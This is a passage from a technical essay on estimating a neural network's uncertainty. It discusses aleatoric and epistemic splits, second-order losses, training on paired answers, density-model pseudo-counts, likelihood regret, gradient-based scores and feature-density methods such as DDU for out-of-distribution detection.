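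Wimmer and colleagues' objection to the aleatoric part is harder to answer. They trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available images. The randomness in the labels did not change, so the estimated aleatoric uncertainty should have stayed about the same. In three of four combinations of dataset and method, it started high and fell as the data grew. Some of the estimated aleatoric uncertainty was therefore ignorance, as one would expect if the ensemble members shared that ignorance.

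The measured uncertainty also depended on how the classifiers represented it. For shapes from a class absent from training, an ensemble gave higher estimates of both kinds of uncertainty, while the increase under a Laplace approximation was almost entirely epistemic. Both methods received the same images, so the split between the two kinds was partly a product of the method.

Researchers also still disagree about the definitions discussed in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) rejects in its title the usual description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more knowledge could remove.

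A better formula would still use only the members' predictions. For the alternating coin, the variance, the mutual information and the spread are all close to zero, because every model the observer considers makes the same mistake. To detect it, the observer needs a model that can use the previous flip, or a test of the predictions against the order of the flips.

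## Can a single model be made to reveal its ignorance?

Ensembles and posteriors measure ignorance by comparing many models, so they miss errors that all the models share. Researchers have also tried to measure ignorance with one trained network. The likelihood p(x|θ̂) contains no information about other parameter settings, so every such method has to add something to it. Some methods need extra data, some update the model on the new input, and others assume something about how evidence from one input applies to another.

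### Predicting a distribution over probabilities

The most direct approach is to train the network to output its own uncertainty. A second-order network predicts a distribution Q over the possible values of the probability of heads, rather than the single probability an ordinary network predicts. Q should be wide for the observer who had seen one head and one tail and narrow for the observer with 2,000 flips, although its mean is 0.5 in both cases.

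The training data contain flips, not probabilities, so the loss has to compare Q with single outcomes. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) examines the losses that researchers had proposed. The simplest one averages the ordinary loss over probabilities drawn from Q. After one head and one tail, the average log loss per flip is 1 nat for a uniform Q and 0.693 for a Q with all its weight on 0.5. Minimising this loss therefore produces complete certainty after two flips. Bengs and colleagues prove that the same happens at every sample size, for both log loss and squared error.

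A common remedy adds a penalty to the loss for each training example, equal to λ times the KL divergence from Q to the uniform distribution. For the coin with log loss, the optimal Q is then exactly the posterior after 1/λ flips in the observed proportions. If λ = 0.1, Q is as wide after 100,000 flips as after ten. Setting λ to 1/n would give the correct posterior for n flips, but the designer would have to supply the sample size. For a photograph, the designer could not do this because nobody knows how many of the training images are relevant to it.

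The coin simulations in the same paper do not show this fixed width. With λ = 1, the entropy of Q fell from 8.2 bits after 100 flips to 3.2 bits after 100,000. The reported values depend almost entirely on n/λ. Applying the penalty once to the whole dataset, which amounts to a form of Bayesian inference, would produce that pattern. The simulations therefore seem to use a different loss from the one in the theorems.

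Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that no loss function can make a learner report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. The main reason is that when the data contain one outcome at a time, the expected loss of any given report depends only on the mean of the learner's belief. Suppose two learners both expect heads half the time, but one has a wide belief about the probability of heads and the other a narrow one. Every possible report has the same expected loss for both learners, so no loss can make the wide report the single best choice for the first and the narrow report the single best choice for the second.

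One part of their theorem is too strong. It rules out every continuous loss that falls as Q's mean probability for the observed outcome rises, but the squared error of Q's mean is such a loss, and an honest report minimises it. The general conclusion still holds, because that loss ignores the width of Q and so gives the learner no reason to report the width honestly. Bengs and colleagues infer that learning at this level has to be Bayesian and needs a prior, which influences how much uncertainty the learner reports.

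These results concern how to learn Q, not whether Q is useful for describing uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) still builds its measures on second-order distributions.

### Two answers to the same question

Single outcomes determine only the mean of a belief, but pairs of outcomes also determine its variance. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) therefore trains a network on two independent answers to each question. The network predicts the first answer from the question alone, then predicts the second from the question and the first answer. The paper calls using the first answer "cheating", by analogy with a student who needs to look at a neighbour's answer only when they don't know it themselves.

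Suppose a bag contains many coins. Half land heads 90% of the time and half land heads 10% of the time, and the network cannot tell them apart. It gives heads a probability of 0.5. Two flips of the same coin both land heads with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so after one head the probability of another is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. The measure of ignorance is

V(y|x) = p(y|x) × [p(y|y, x) − p(y|x)]

where p(y|y, x) is the probability of answer y when the first answer was also y. Here V = 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. Each coin's true probability differs from 0.5 by 0.4, and 0.4² is also 0.16. If all the coins were fair, the first flip would not change the prediction, and V would be zero.

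The match is exact when the network's predictions for pairs are calibrated. Johnson and colleagues prove that V then equals the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, over all the questions the network treats alike. By Chebyshev's inequality, if V is 0.0001 for a group of coins that the network puts at 50%, at least 95% of them have a true probability between 45.5% and 54.5%.

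This result requires more than one answer per question, unless we make assumptions about the true probabilities. A bag might contain only fair coins, or it might contain half coins that always land heads and half that always land tails. If someone flips each coin once, about half the flips land heads in either case. If they flip each coin twice, about a quarter of the coins land heads both times in the first case, and half do in the second.

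Pairs can also expose an error that a whole ensemble shares. In the earlier example of a coin that alternates between heads and tails, every model treated the flips as independent, so the models agreed. Suppose the observer runs the sequence twice and pairs the two results for each position. A model that ignores position still predicts heads with probability 0.5, but it learns that the second result always matches the first. V is then 0.25, the largest possible value for two outcomes.

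An experiment on image labels showed the same advantage. CIFAR-10H contains labels from more than 50 people for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, so the share of people who choose each label is a good estimate of the true probability. Johnson and colleagues trained networks to predict those shares and compared each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual error. In a harder version of the task, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

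| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Distance-aware network, its own variance | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Distance-aware network, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Standard network, trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

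The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder task, but its members disagreed no more than before. Training on pairs gave estimates close to the actual error in both versions.

For language, Johnson and colleagues use the ratio C = p(y|x)/p(y|y, x), where the denominator is the probability of giving the answer y again after it has been given once. If the model is calibrated, the share of generated answers that the true source would never give is at most the average of 1 − C. For the bridge that opened in either 1871 or 1874, a well-trained model of pairs would give each year a probability of 0.5 as the first answer, then repeat that answer with probability 1. C is 0.5, so the bound is one half, which matches the share of answers that would be wrong. For a fair coin toss, C is 1 because the first result doesn't change the probability of the second.

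The researchers tested the ratio C on a transformer with 19 million parameters that produced statements about individual digits of π, such as "That's an even number". Early digits appeared more often in training than later ones. The share of false statements was usually at or slightly below 1 − C. Discarding statements with C far from 1 left about as few false statements as filtering by token probability or by agreement among sampled answers, or fewer. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and reached about 10,000 in rare cases when the statement was malformed.

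The extra information here is the second answer, which must be independent of the first. If two web pages copied a random answer from the same source, the network would learn that answers repeat and would wrongly attribute the randomness to its own ignorance. The guarantee holds only on average over questions like those in training, so it does not cover unfamiliar inputs.

It also does not extend to a model of whole images without a prompt. Every image is then an answer to the same question, so one training image gives no information about the next. A well-trained model of pairs would treat the two as independent and so give no warning about images of house numbers.

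### Counting with a density model

A second answer is unnecessary if the model can learn from the input itself. In a video game, a program that learns by trial and error needs to explore unfamiliar situations, but it rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so an ordinary count of visits is almost always zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, derive a substitute from two probabilities. Let ρ be the probability that a density model gives a screen, and let ρ′ be the probability it gives the same screen after training on it once more. If the model behaved as though it had counted N sightings among n observations, then

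ρ = N/n and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1)

Substituting n = N/ρ into the second equation and solving for N gives the pseudo-count:

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

With 10 sightings in 100 observations, ρ is 0.1 and ρ′ is 11/101, or about 0.1089, and the formula returns 10. With 1,000 sightings in 10,000 observations, ρ is again 0.1, but ρ′ is about 0.10009, and the formula returns 1,000. The likelihood is the same in both cases, but one more sighting raises it about a hundred times as much in the first case as in the second.

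Bellemare and colleagues prove that, for a weighted mixture of suitable models, observing an input with pseudo-count N changes the posterior by a KL divergence of at most 1/N. A high pseudo-count therefore guarantees that the mixture has little left to learn from the input. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato's disagreement score is also meant to measure how much is left to learn from an input.

In the Atari game Freeway, the pseudo-count was almost zero when the player's chicken first crossed the road, then grew roughly in proportion to the real number of crossings. A bonus for low pseudo-counts also helped a program explore Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Within 50 million frames, the program learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, most of which earlier programs had never reached.

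However, the result depends on how fast the model learns. Suppose each new observation moves the model a fixed fraction α of the way towards it, so that ρ′ = ρ + α(1 − ρ). The formula then reduces to

N = ρ(1 − α)/α

If α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the pseudo-count is 9.9 whether the model was trained on 100 observations or 10,000, because it is the likelihood multiplied by a constant. To recover real counts, α has to shrink in proportion to 1/n, so the update rule has to depend on the sample size.

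Neural networks do not follow such a rule automatically. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which applies the method to PixelCNN, notes that the theory requires a learning rate that decays over time. Someone who has only the trained weights can choose any learning rate for the extra step, and that choice changes the count.

### Refitting the model to one input

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, also measure how far a likelihood can improve, but for a VAE and with many training steps on one image. They keep the decoder fixed and adjust the encoder to raise the ELBO for that image:

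regret(x) = ELBO after adjusting the encoder − ELBO before

The idea is that the encoder already works well for images like its training data, so adjusting it should help unfamiliar images more.

| Training data, test data | Likelihood | Regret, encoder adjusted | Regret, encoder and decoder adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 20.1% | 98.8% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 19.3% | 87.5% | 19.5% |
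| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 46.5% | 71.4% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 100% | 99.4% | 0.2% |

These AUROCs are much higher than those from the likelihood of a single trained VAE, and the score takes less than 0.3 seconds per image to compute. But the score measures how poorly the encoder had encoded the image. It does not measure ignorance about the density, because the decoder and the prior stay the same.

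The last column comes closer to updating the density, but the score fails there because random noise improved less than ordinary photographs almost every time. Xiao and colleagues explain that a decoder with so many weights can fit any single image, familiar or not. Pseudo-counts avoid this problem by limiting the update to what the model would learn from one observation, whereas Xiao and colleagues rely on the short code between encoder and decoder to limit the fit.

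### The size of the gradient

The gradient of an input's log-likelihood with respect to the model's weights shows how an update on that input would change the model, without the update being carried out. At the end of training, these gradients roughly cancel out across the training data, but the gradient for a single unfamiliar input may be large. Dauncey and colleagues prove that a change of coordinates does not affect the gradient.

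Weights differ greatly in scale, so the natural way to measure the gradient's size is the Fisher information metric:

s(x) = ∇ℓ(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

Here ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient, and F is the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over samples from the model. With n training examples, F⁻¹/n approximates the posterior covariance in well-behaved models, so s(x)/n approximates the variance of the log-likelihood across the posterior. In the earlier example of a Gaussian with an unknown mean, the gradient at x is x and F is 1, so s(x) is 16 at x = 4. Then s(x)/n is 1.6 for ten training points and 0.016 for a thousand, which matches the exact variances.

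The score before division is 16 in both cases, so a user still has to supply n. Even n is not enough when some measurements are recorded less often than others. In the example with two measurements, the points (4, 0) and (0, 4) both score 16, even though only ten of the 1,000 records included the first measurement. F is computed from complete samples that the model generates, so it does not reflect which measurements were missing from the records.

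For a Glow with 44 million weights, F would take up about 7,700 terabytes, so Dauncey and colleagues replace it with one number per layer, the squared length of that layer's gradient. They fit a Gaussian to the logarithm of each length on held-out training images and flag images whose lengths are improbable. Because this can also flag unusually small gradients, the method is closer to a typicality test on gradients than to an estimate of posterior variance.

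The table compares it with the ordinary typicality test on single images. For the diffusion models, both methods use only the last denoising step.

| Model and training data | Test data | Typicality | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 77.3% | 94.6% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 36.8% | 51.6% |
| Diffusion, CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 69.7% | 96.4% |
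| Diffusion, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.1% | 55.7% |
| Diffusion, CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 34.1% | 56.6% |

The gradient score worked very well for models trained on faces, but much less well for those trained on the more varied CIFAR-10. It also struggled with a VAE that generated poor samples. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having more layers to measure, 1,353 compared with the diffusion model's 276.

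### Density as a sign of evidence

Posterior Networks (2020) and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, or DDU (2023), return to Bishop's idea of using density, but measure it on a classifier's internal features instead of raw images. Both need only one pass through one network. A Posterior Network fits a flow to the features of each class. It multiplies the density at a new input's features by the number of training examples in that class, and treats the result as a count of evidence for the class. DDU fits one Gaussian per class to the features of a trained classifier and treats low density as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

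The reasoning is sound if knowledge comes from nearby examples. Among n training examples, about n × p(z) × v fall in a small region of volume v around the features z. If a region contains a thousandth of the distribution, about one example falls there in a training set of 1,000, and about 1,000 fall there in a training set of a million. The density is the same in both cases, so DDU's score, which uses only density, can rank inputs for one model but cannot show how much data the model had. Posterior Networks also include the number of training examples.

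Both methods also assume that examples with similar features are informative about each other. Bengs and colleagues point out that a dataset usually contains at most one label for any exact input, so a learner can estimate a probability only by treating nearby inputs as alike. In a neural network, training determines how near is near enough. A classifier that separates cats from dogs by the shape of their ears might give a fox the features of a dog. The density would then be high, so the method would count a lot of evidence about an animal the network had never seen. DDU reduces this risk by constraining the network so that different inputs keep different features.

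A count of nearby examples can also overstate a model's epistemic uncertainty. For example, Bellagente and colleagues' flow behaved like a straight-line fit, so data from one region narrowed the error bar in another.

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg place DDU among the best methods for OOD detection, even though it needs little computation. That rating supports the claim that the features separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, but not the claim that density measures the amount of evidence. Li and colleagues' experiment on classifier features gives a reason to distinguish the two claims, because a worse density fit improved detection. Posterior Networks have a further problem, because they train with essentially the penalised loss that Bengs and colleagues criticised. The density adds information that this loss lacks, but the strength of the penalty still affects the network's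 uncertainty estimates.

Low density is a better sign of ignorance about labels than about the density itself. If a region contains no training examples, the data give a classifier no direct evidence about which label is right there, but they do give a generative model evidence that the density is low. In Gupta and colleagues' grid of nine narrow Gaussians, for example, the data strongly supported a density near zero between the centres, so a method that treated this low density as a sign of ignorance would be wrong.
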